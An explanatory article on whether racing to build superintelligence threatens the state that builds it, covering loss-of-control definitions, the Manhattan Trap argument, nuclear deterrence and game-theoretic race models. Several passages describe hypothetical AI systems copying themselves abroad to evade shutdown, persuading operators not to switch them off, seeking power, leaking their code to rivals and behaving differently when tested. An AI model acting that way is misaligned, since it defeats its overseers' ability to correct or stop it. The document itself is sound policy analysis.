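# Uncontrolled Superintelligence as a Threat to the State That Builds It

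## What does it mean to call superintelligence a threat to the state that builds it?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including scientific research, programming, military planning and persuasion. It does not exist yet. Many people in government and industry think that it could arrive soon, and that the first country to build it would gain enormous power over the others. Most discussion of superintelligence as a security problem therefore starts from the fear that a rival will build it first. A smaller group of researchers and policy analysts argues that a state should also fear its own project. A state that races to build superintelligence may lose control of it or frighten other states into attacking, and either could leave the state less safe than if it had not raced.

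### Superintelligence and "SI"

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be well beyond that, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice. The two usually come up together because AGI might lead quickly to superintelligence. Once AI can do AI research, each generation can help design the next, and progress may speed up sharply. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, respondents gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AGI within a decade.

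American official language has recently made the word harder to use. On September 29, 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Donald Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that federal agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications. The new label covers AI of every kind. When a reporter asked in November whether AI might have caused a failure that grounded flights across the country, the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, replied, "We call it 'SI' around here", an exchange recorded by Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*

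The administration's slogans changed in the same way. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted in the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), described a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence". On the government's website, *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan* now uses "super intelligence" where that phrase had "artificial intelligence". *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the home page of SI.gov, lists faster permits for data centers, exports of American chips and models, and lessons for schoolchildren. The administration uses "SI" as its name for AI in general, so an American official who promises to win the race for super intelligence may mean little more than outselling China. Superintelligence, as one word, keeps its narrower meaning.

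### Losing control

Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Suppose a government agency puts an AI system in charge of its computer networks and later finds it pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. The staff shut it down, but it has already copied itself to servers abroad, and the copies carry on.

Experts disagree on how bad things must get before the term "loss of control" applies. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organization Apollo Research, compared definitions from research and law and found no common one. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by AI safety experts, reserves the term for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines it much more broadly, so a system could qualify by departing from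 rules its operators had set. Some researchers tie loss of control to superintelligence, while others think a less capable machine would be enough.

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. The mildest, "deviation", causes some harm, but less than the economic threshold US security agencies use for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain, though this may take great effort and expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. In September 2026, AI companies disclosed that AI agents had breached outside systems during testing, including government websites. Incidents like these are at the mild end of this scale as long as the operators can still switch the agents off.

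A state has reason to worry about losing control of a superintelligence it builds, even if it doesn't believe the result could be human extinction. A limited loss of control could wreck its power grid, its banks or its military networks. Even if the government eventually regained control, the country would still have suffered a national disaster that the state itself had caused.

### Racing, the security dilemma and securitization

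Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to get ahead of a rival, accepting less time for safety. A laboratory is racing if it cuts the testing of a new model from six months to six weeks because a foreign competitor is about to release one, but not if it works quickly and still finishes its tests.

Races between states often grow out of a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Nuclear weapons are the standard example. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. The Soviet Union then built its own, both sides stockpiled weapons, and the United States ended up in more danger than before, even though it had won the race to the bomb. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) notes that President John F. Kennedy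 put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even.

AI could produce the same pattern. Rendall and colleagues describe the worry that AI might find an adversary's missile submarines or enable a leak-proof missile defense, either of which would weaken the adversary's ability to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this and argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if superintelligence were behind them. But even unjustified fear can drive a security dilemma, and AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side must guess how far ahead the other is.

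Scholars of international relations use the word "securitization" for presenting an issue, mostly through speech, as a threat to survival. This justifies emergency measures and moves the issue to security institutions. For example, a government that treats an epidemic as a health problem pays for clinics, but it may close the borders and bring in the army if it calls the epidemic a threat to the nation's survival. Both sides of the argument about racing to build superintelligence describe it as a matter of survival, so both can securitize it.

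### The view that the only danger is coming second

The case for racing rests on the idea of a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let one state overpower or dictate to all others. If superintelligence would give its first owner such a lead, and the owner could keep it under control, then the builder need only fear that somebody else will finish first.

The best-known official statement of this view came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The first recommendation in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in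 every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", so it was asking for something close to superintelligence. All 12 members voted to approve the report.

Two recommendations to Congress followed. The first was to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The second was to have the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX Rating", the top priority in the military's purchasing system. Neither is about keeping the resulting system under control. The rating is a clear case of securitization, because it would treat chips for a commercial technology like parts for an urgent weapons program.

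The commission explained its reasoning in the report's chapter on emerging technologies, where it wrote that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies, especially those with "first mover advantages", will tip the balance of power in its favor. A year later it applied the same logic to quantum computing. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes the commission's annual report as predicting that whoever leads in quantum and AI "will control the encryption of the digital economy". Trump has made a similar claim about AI: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

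The view has weaknesses even on its own terms. At most one country can win, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and it may not be the United States. It is also unclear whether China is in the same race. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI. The loss-of-control argument, however, is an objection to the other assumption, that the winner could control what it had built.

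### The loss-of-control argument

The argument is that a system powerful enough to overcome every rival state could also overcome the state that built it, if that state could not control it. Racing makes control less likely because it leaves less time to learn how to control such a system. On this view, a state that races endangers its own security even if no rival ever catches up.

This argument appeals to self-interest, so a government can accept it without putting humanity's welfare above its own or trusting its rival's intentions. It also relies on the racers' belief about how powerful superintelligence would be, which is why one paper making the case called the problem the "Manhattan Trap".

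The project could endanger its builder in two ways: the superintelligence could escape control, or rivals could attack to stop the project. Rivals might use cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centers and chip factories. They could have good reason to do so even if the builder's engineers had made no mistakes, since Beijing would have most cause to fear a superintelligence that reliably obeyed Washington.

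The two dangers therefore call for different precautions. Better methods of control would reduce the risk of escape but could make an attack more tempting to rivals. Secrecy might delay an attack, but AI Frontiers argues that it would rule out the open research needed to solve the control problem. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime, relies on the danger of attack, since states would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

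### Four other security worries about AI

Officials who call AI a security threat often mean something else, and it is easy to count them as converts when they are not.

People who call AI a threat to their country most often mean that a rival will use it against them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission warned in 2024 that China was developing AI for unmanned weapons, military decision-making and "cognitive warfare". Its 2026 report, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), dealt with exports of advanced chips to China and with the data and cybersecurity risks of using Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The threat in each case comes from a foreign power, so someone with only this worry has a reason to race to stay ahead of it.

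Misuse by terrorists is a separate problem. AI might help a small group invent a new biological weapon, for example. In that case the system does what its user asks, and the danger comes from who is using it. Governments can respond without slowing development, by restricting access to dangerous models and guarding them against theft.

Military AI could also cause accidents. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and might tempt a weaker nuclear power to let a machine make launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. The machine might then miss something a human officer would have understood. This danger comes from trusting AI that is not good enough, whereas the loss-of-control argument is about AI that is too capable to restrain. The two dangers can overlap, since a weapon that nobody can recall is also out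 of control. But a government can keep AI away from its nuclear weapons and still race to superintelligence.

The fear of concentrated power at home is closest to the loss-of-control argument, because it also concerns harm to the builder and is a reason not to race. Whoever ran a system stronger than foreign armies would also be stronger than Congress, the courts and the police. AI Frontiers warns that one corrupt official or a successful coup could then end American democracy. But this requires someone to control the system. An official may therefore fear a president or a company with superintelligence and still think it quite unlikely that the system itself would escape.

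### Three levels of acceptance

Even when officials do talk about losing control, they may accept more or less of the argument. An official may:

1. acknowledge loss of control as a risk;
2. call it a threat to his or her own state;
3. change policy on racing because of it.

The first level, admitting the risk, commits a person to very little. In February 2025 Axios (2025) asked Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the AGI program to the USCC, about the danger of humans losing control. Kuiken agreed that there were "definitely risks along the way", but still wanted the United States to have the capability before China did. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, said he would worry more about complacency while China surged ahead than about a lack of regulation. If admitting the risk were enough to count Kuiken as persuaded, he would be classed as a critic of the race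 even though he was one of its chief sponsors.

Someone who accepts the second level, that an uncontrolled superintelligence could ruin the United States, may still conclude that the United States must build superintelligence first to have time to build it carefully. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued this way for a large American lead.

Judging the third level requires looking at decisions and the reasons for them, as well as words. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" and later that month signed an accord with leading AI executives on the safety of the most advanced models. The remark suggests that Trump had not reached even the first level. The accord might suggest the third, but it was voluntary, and it came during a public debate about slowing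 AI in which two leading companies had already pledged to slow down. A president can sign such a document to calm the public or to head off legislation. Better evidence would be a law, budget or treaty that slowed development or set conditions on it, together with a record that officials adopted it because they feared losing control.

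## Why would losing control endanger the builder's own security?

The idea that a state can lose control of its own inventions was familiar in American defense circles well before superintelligence became a political issue. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, explained it in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Later writers applied the same reasoning to superintelligence, where an accident could be far worse.

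### Technology roulette

The American military tries to stay technologically ahead of every possible enemy. Danzig understood why, but warned that superiority is not the same as security. Based on the record of nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks, Danzig expected AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems to cause accidents too, because they are complex, new and opaque, and interact with each other. Danzig predicted that sooner or later the American national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates".

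Superiority is usually justified as a way to deter enemies, but deterrence does not prevent accidents. Superiority also tends not to last, because other countries soon acquire the new technology, often with lower safety standards. A pathogen or AI system that escapes from a foreign laboratory could do as much harm in the United States as in the country where it was developed. Danzig therefore wanted the United States to help its opponents keep control of their technology. He had little faith in keeping "humans in the loop" and thought that nobody could reliably estimate the risks.

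Danzig recommended that the military plan for accidents and design systems that are easier to recover from when they fail, but he did not tell it to stop competing. His advice is sensible if the country survives the accident. Paul Scharre went a little further in a *Foreign Affairs* article that CNAS (2019) excerpted, arguing that countries rushing to deploy unsafe AI endanger themselves as much as their opponents. But he saw no need to fear a "robot uprising" and expected the real threat to come from humans.

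### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, brought the machine itself into the argument. They start from the racers' own beliefs and take no position on how likely loss of control is. Their case runs in four steps:

1. A state has reason to race only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage.
2. A system able to overpower the world's militaries could also overpower the state that built it.
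3. If the state lost control of the system, the system might act against it.
4. Racing makes losing control more likely.

If this is right, the power that makes superintelligence worth racing for also makes it a threat to the state that builds it. An advocate of racing cannot easily reply that the system would be too weak to threaten its builder, because a system that weak would not be worth racing for. In the subtitle of an essay announced on *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre similarly predicts that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it".

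Katzke and Futerman also assume that governments are reasonably rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about their own survival. A ruler willing to risk the country for a chance at world domination could accept all four steps and race anyway.

### Would the advantage be decisive?

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only under two conditions. The leader's military power would have to grow too quickly for other states to build their own systems or attack its project. The system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a state cannot dictate terms to a rival that can still destroy several of its cities. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes one way a system could defeat deterrence, a "wonder weapon" that gets through cyber defenses and disables the enemy's command systems.

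James Fearon doubts that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection produced with RAND, he points to North Korea. It has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. To change that, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs all at once, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defense would have to stop smuggled bombs as well as missiles. And if a general chose the direction of an attack by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence could not know the result before the order went out.

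Fearon is also suspicious of the concept of superintelligence. He writes that "vastly exceeds human capabilities" is "more of a placeholder than a definition". If people may credit superintelligence with any power that the laws of physics allow, they can get around every proposed defense by imagining a new power. If a government cuts its nuclear command system off from outside networks to keep hackers out, someone can always answer that a superintelligence would brainwash the officers. Fearon compares this to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go.

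Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They note that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare has turned out to be a real risk. This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses superintelligence as vague, but it does not show that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues concede that people speculating about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

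Fearon's military argument is strong, but it weakens the case for racing more than the case against it. If no country can gain a decisive advantage, coming second is not a catastrophe, and Fearon concludes that there is less reason for an expensive arms race or a preemptive attack. He says he has no "considered views" on whether AI systems with their own agency could threaten global security.

Fearon's reasons for confidence also don't carry over easily to an AI system that has escaped control. Nuclear deterrence works on governments because they have cities to lose, and an escaped system would have none. In another chapter of the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage warns that deterrence may not restrain AI systems from escalating as it does humans. Many of Fearon's countermeasures are also meant to keep out a foreign attacker, but an escaped system might already be running inside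 the networks of the state that built it.

AI could also give the United States a large advantage that isn't decisive. American weapons might be ten years ahead of China's, but China could still retaliate with nuclear missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that pursuing such a lead does not count as a race to AGI, because a race needs a finish line and here the loser could still catch up. The United States would then have less reason to hurry, but the danger from its own system might not shrink by as much. A system far too weak to defeat China's nuclear forces could still shut down the American power grid, especially if Americans had put it in charge of the grid.

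The argument therefore holds in a weaker form, closer to Danzig's, in which the builder risks a severe accident rather than its own destruction. A government might reasonably accept some risk of such an accident in exchange for a long military lead, so this version supports more caution but not necessarily giving up the competition.

### Could the system overpower its builder?

Superintelligence would be able to act by itself, whereas a nuclear bomb stays where it is until somebody launches it. Katzke and Futerman point out that this autonomy is a large part of superintelligence's military value.

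One objection is that the power to defeat rivals might belong to the state and its AI together. If an AI system designs a superb drone, but people run the factories and officers decide when to launch, the country has gained a military advantage that the system cannot use alone. Fearon gives this objection some support, though he makes the point for a different purpose. A brilliant weapon design still has to pass through factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with each other, and each decision is a chance for somebody to notice that something is wrong.

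Rendall and colleagues doubt that people would be much of an obstacle to a superintelligence. Besides copying itself elsewhere, it could hack into critical systems to gain bargaining power, or persuade its operators not to switch it off. They also cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its source code to foreign governments with engineering instructions and a promise of world domination. The builder might then face its own system working for a rival.

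Competition would also tend to remove human control over military AI. Brundage expects procurement rules and a preference for human control to slow the military's use of AI, but thinks delay will become intolerable once other states are moving faster. A government that insists on human approval at every stage gives up some speed. A race therefore gives the builder a reason to hand over more control, which partly determines whether a system strong enough to beat foreign armies could also beat its builder.

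### Would it want to?

A system able to overpower its builder could still leave it alone, but a superintelligence that could defeat every army on Earth might have little to fear from humans and little to gain by cooperating with them. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that even misaligned AGI, whose goals differ from those of its makers, would probably cooperate with people or avoid them. That argument is based on how "mutually-powerful agents" come to coexist, so it may not apply to a superintelligence so much more powerful than humans.

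A superintelligence could do harm without being hostile. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who observed that somebody running a hydroelectric project may flood an anthill without hating ants. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and is not switched off. Systems with quite different goals might therefore all try to gain power and avoid shutdown.

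Rendall and colleagues compare this to neorealism, a theory of international relations that explains why states seek power even when they are not aggressive. States live in "anarchy", meaning only that no higher authority protects them from each other. A state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with a hierarchy and put itself at the top. But if its superintelligence escaped its control, the AI might take the top place, and the state that had won the race would be a subordinate like all the others.

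Under the same theory, a conflict could begin even if both sides wanted to cooperate. People who feared that an AI system was about to gain an advantage over them would have a reason to shut it down. Anticipating this, the system would have a reason to act first. This security dilemma weakens the hope that a system inclined to cooperate would be safe.

Competition between states may also affect what kind of AI gets built. Governments are likely to demand systems that serve their own interests, and governments that care less about power may lose influence to those that care more. The most powerful systems would then come from states trying to expand their influence, which is worrying because people might one day have to restrain those systems.

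All this makes conflict plausible but doesn't establish how likely it is. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar, whose review of the evidence Rendall and colleagues cite, concluded that year that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

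### Does racing make losing control more likely?

Katzke and Futerman argue that if a superintelligence would give its builder a decisive advantage, losing control of it is both more likely and worse. To provide that advantage, it would need to beat every other advanced AI system and any alliance of armies and AI systems formed against it. One country could get that far ahead only if its AI were improving extremely fast, perhaps because AI systems were doing the research. Suppose engineers need a year to learn how to supervise a new system, but a much more capable one arrives every month. Their existing methods may not work on each new system, and they would have no time to invent others.

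A country might instead pull ahead slowly, through small gains over many years. Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely, because rivals would see it coming and intervene, and because leaked knowledge would help them keep up. If Katzke and Futerman are wrong, a leader could gain a decisive advantage and still have time to learn how to control its systems. That would be a problem for their argument, but it would also weaken the case for rushing.

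Racing adds to the danger by moving money and researchers from controlling AI to making it more capable, and by tempting governments to choose faster but riskier methods. It also makes cooperation on safety harder for the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues add the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several groups each decide for themselves whether a technology is safe enough. Because their judgments will differ, the least cautious group can determine the outcome for everyone.

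Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they fairly present a good argument against slowing down. Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as their designers or users intend, may depend on advanced AI, because researchers need powerful systems to study and could use them to do some of the research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher. If progress in safety depends on progress in capabilities, slowing both down may not make anyone much safer.

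This is a reason to keep developing AI, but not quite a reason to race. A state could build a more capable system and study it for a year before building the next, but not if it were trying to stay three months ahead of a rival.

Alignment might also turn out to be easy. If operators can easily keep a superintelligence under control, even in a hurry, the loss-of-control argument fails. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) compares a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first country with superintelligence to overpower the rest, with an "extinction doctrine", whose supporters expect humanity to lose control. The two camps largely agree on how fast AI will develop and how powerful it will become, but they disagree about whether its operators can control it.

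The dangers of foreign attack and concentrated power at home would remain. People might also hand over decisions one by one to obedient AI systems until nobody was really in control of society. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that these risks rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. Rendall and colleagues warn that an aligned system may not stay aligned, particularly if it must compete with misaligned ones, and that early success could make governments complacent.

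A state racing to build superintelligence would have to bet that alignment is easy before it knew whether it was. Good behavior in tests is weak evidence that a system is aligned, because the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behavior. If the state bet wrong, it might have no chance to correct the mistake, whereas a state that was more cautious than it needed to be would have lost only time.

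### War and the loss of democracy

Katzke and Futerman see loss of control as one of three barriers between a racing state and a meaningful victory. Before it faces that barrier, the state has to avoid a war with rivals who fear its success. Katzke and Futerman can think of only three situations in which it would be safe from attack. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race. They might not know how far the project had got, but data centers on that scale are very hard to hide. Or they might think they could still win, but that requires a close race, which leaves the leader no spare time for safety. The plan to build up a long lead and spend part of it on careful work would therefore increase the risk of attack.

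Espionage creates a similar problem. Chinese spies could end the American lead by stealing the system, and if they can't steal it, China has more reason to use force. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a war would follow, since leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction will not risk nuclear war over it. But those leaders are also unlikely to worry about losing control of their own system.

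The last barrier, the concentration of power at home, would remain even if the state avoided war and kept its superintelligence under control. Katzke and Futerman argue that, to protect democracy, the system would have to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers should. Designing it to do so is a legal and ethical problem as well as a technical one, and a rushed, secret project would leave little room for that work. Americans who want to race usually say they want to protect democracy from China, but they could lose democracy at home even if they won the race.

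### Is the danger to the builder or to everyone?

Losing control would not clearly endanger the builder more than other countries. Katzke and Futerman write that it would leave "all humanity", and not just the state responsible, extremely vulnerable. If humanity went extinct, it would not matter who had built the system. In a smaller disaster, the builder would probably be hit first, because the system would be running on the builder's computers and might have access to the builder's military networks. Even then, the system could spread abroad and do more damage in countries with weaker defenses.

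A shared danger gives each state an interest in the other's safety. Brundage notes that neither the United States nor China would benefit if the other lost control of its AI entirely. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. But the danger can also cause suspicion. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, suggests that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could control AGI built by an American company. They would then have reason to fear the project even if they trusted American intentions.

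An uncontrolled superintelligence that threatens everyone also threatens the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman quote the political scientist Nathan Sears, who observed that no state can survive if humanity does not. But a state cannot escape this danger just by giving up its own project, since a rival might build a system that is equally hard to control.

Katzke and Futerman admit this, and give an example in which a rational government builds superintelligence anyway. In the example, the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it goes ahead. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers Chinese supremacy as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead because that carries the lower chance of disaster.

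The result depends heavily on treating Chinese supremacy and human extinction as equally bad. If Washington considered Chinese supremacy only half as bad, and was sure China could control its system, the two choices would be equally bad. Even on the original assumptions, holding back would be safer if an agreement with China, verified by inspections, reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 percent to 5 percent.

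Katzke and Futerman therefore think the two countries are in a trust dilemma, or assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do so, and to race if it does not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) formalizes similar reasoning in a model where the harm from losing control determines whether a moratorium is in a state's own interest.

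## When does the risk make racing a bad bet for a state?

A government deciding whether to race has to weigh the chance of disaster against the advantage of winning and guess what its rival will do. It can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, to work out how large the risk must be before holding back is the better bet.

### A game between two states

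The game below is an original illustration with made-up numbers, not a published model. Two states each decide, once and without knowing the other's decision, whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. Each state scores the possible outcomes as follows:

- 6 if both states hold back;
- 10 if it wins the race and control holds;
- −10 if its rival wins and control holds;
- −100 if anyone loses control, which is equally bad for both states.

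A state that races alone wins if it keeps control. If both states race and control is kept, each has an even chance of winning. The probability of losing control is *p* if one state races and *q* if both do, and *q* is higher because a contested race leaves less time for safety. The scores are based on the assumption that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive advantage.

Suppose a state is sure that its rival will hold back. If it also holds back, it scores 6. If it races, it scores 10 with probability 1 − *p* and −100 with probability *p*, for an average of 10 − 110*p*. Holding back is better when that average is below 6, which happens when *p* is above 4/110, or about 3.6 percent.

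With H for the value of mutual restraint, W for winning and −C for losing control, the general rule is to hold back if

*p* > (W − H) / (W + C).

The numerator is what a state gains by winning instead of sharing in mutual restraint, and the denominator is the difference in value between victory and catastrophe. A government that scored catastrophe at −1,000 would hold back at a risk of 0.4 percent. One that expected winning to bring lasting control of the world might score victory at 50, and would accept any risk up to 29 percent. The threshold would also fall, to 0.9 percent, if mutual restraint were worth 9 because the two states shared the benefits of safer AI.

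### How the risk changes the game

The table shows a state's average score in each situation, for three estimates of the risk.

| Risk if one races / if both race | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / 2% | 6 | 8.9 | −10.9 | −2 |
| 10% / 15% | 6 | −1 | −19 | −15 |
| 10% / 25% | 6 | −1 | −19 | −25 |

At the lowest risk, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing scores 8.9 rather than 6 if the other state holds back, and −2 rather than −10.9 if it races. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and score −2, although each would score 6 if neither raced. Promises not to race would do little to prevent this, because each state would gain by breaking its own.

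At 10 and 15 percent, the same two states are in an assurance game, where each does best by matching its rival. If the rival holds back, a state gets 6 by holding back and −1 by racing. If the rival races, it gets −15 by racing and −19 by holding back. Both holding back and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, since neither state gains by changing course alone. The states can reach the better outcome, in which both hold back, without complete trust, because with these numbers a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about a 36 percent chance that its rival will.

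In the last row, a second racer adds so much danger that holding back is best even if the rival races. The state would rather risk defeat (−19) than join the race (−25). If one racer creates a 10 percent risk, holding back becomes the better choice when the risk from two racers exceeds 19 percent. Two independent projects, each with a 10 percent chance of escaping control, would create a combined risk of exactly 19 percent.

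The first row suggests that safety research could lead states to race well before the danger of losing control has gone. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States and China work together on this research, so that whoever first deploys superintelligence knows how to align it. If their work cut the risks from 10 and 15 percent to 1 and 2 percent, it would turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Two states that had held back out of fear would now race, and each would score −2 instead of 6. States that had been racing anyway would improve from −15 to −2, so this is hardly a reason to avoid safety research.

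### A believer and a skeptic

The two states may also disagree about the risk. Suppose one government, the believer, puts the risk at 10 percent if one state races and 15 percent if both do, while the other, the skeptic, puts it at 1 and 2 percent. The skeptic expects to do better by racing, whatever the believer does. The believer can predict that the skeptic will race. It then expects −15 from joining the race and −19 from staying out, so it races too.

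Persuading one government is therefore not enough. The persuaded government accepts the loss-of-control argument and still races, taking what it believes is a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Since both governments would be racing, an outside observer could not tell from their behavior which one was worried.

A believer with higher estimates of the risk, 10 and 25 percent, would stay out of the race. But it would still score only −19, because its rival would be racing.

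Two states that both believe in the risk can still end up racing if each thinks the other doubts it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), argues that cooperation needs "common knowledge" of the risks. Washington must see the danger, know that Beijing sees it, and know that Beijing knows Washington sees it. The two governments would also need ways to check on each other. Katzke and Futerman suggest that one state could commit to holding back as long as the other does. A public promise is a weak commitment, since a government that breaks it loses only some credibility. A stronger one would change the payoffs so that the state would be worse off racing, even if its rival raced.

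### Does a second racer add to the danger?

Published models support the basic logic of a threshold, but they make different assumptions about what happens when both sides race.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, each of two countries either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them gets there first. The winner receives a payoff A, and the loser receives a smaller payoff B, which is still positive because the loser can adopt the technology later. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance *x*, below one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the harm from misuse and conflict between great powers as well as from loss of control.

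A country that accelerates against a careful rival raises its chance of winning from one half to 1 − *x*. On average it gains (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) and loses *c*. If the gain exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma; if *c* is larger, they are in what the report calls a coordination game, with the same two stable outcomes as an assurance game. In an invented example, first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and the slower country has a one in four chance of winning. The gain from accelerating is then 2, so mutual caution is stable if *c* is above 2. Despite the report's title, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the advantage of coming first outweighs the risk.

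*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by an author who teaches philosophy, uses a formula closer to the one above and sets the value of a mutual pause at zero. If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the risk reaches 10 percent. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The post notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more, so on their own estimates an agreement to hold back could be stable.

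A reader of the post objected that leaders have personal stakes too, since superintelligence might let an aging ruler live almost forever. This is speculative, but it would matter a great deal. In the two-state game, a ruler who assigned victory a value of 100 would race at any risk below 47 percent.

In the basic RAND model, the harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. In the post's basic model, only the winner's system matters, so a second racer adds no risk. A state whose rival is racing therefore always does better to race too in both models. Abraham and colleagues list this among the limits of their model. According to the post, pausing could become the only stable outcome if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe.

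Whether racing is a bad bet for a state probably depends on how quickly the first superintelligence would act. If it could shut down every other project within days, a second project would add danger mainly by making both sides hurry. If several systems could exist side by side for months, each would be another chance for something to go wrong, and staying out of the race would make more sense.

### Time and trust

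In the two-state game, each state decides only once, but real governments can change their minds every year. Abraham and colleagues also model a second version, in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives and earn returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Under one possible strategy, both start carefully, but if either accelerates, both accelerate in every later round.

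The threat of later punishment works best when AGI is probably far away. A country that cheats loses many years of the benefits of cooperation, as long as mutual caution brings greater benefits in the meantime than mutual acceleration. If AGI could arrive in the next round, a cheater has few future benefits to lose, and the balance between the first-mover advantage and the risk matters more. Governments that expect superintelligence soon are therefore least able to rely on this threat. A later RAND model (Root 2026, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*) adds cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment, which could create conditions for cooperation.

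Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at an assurance game, but by a different route. They use numbers only to rank the outcomes, and they start from the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind. Racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They then make three changes:

1. They lower mutual racing from 2 to 1, because of the catastrophic risks.
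2. They lower racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage.
3. They raise mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation reduces the risks and may ease military tension.

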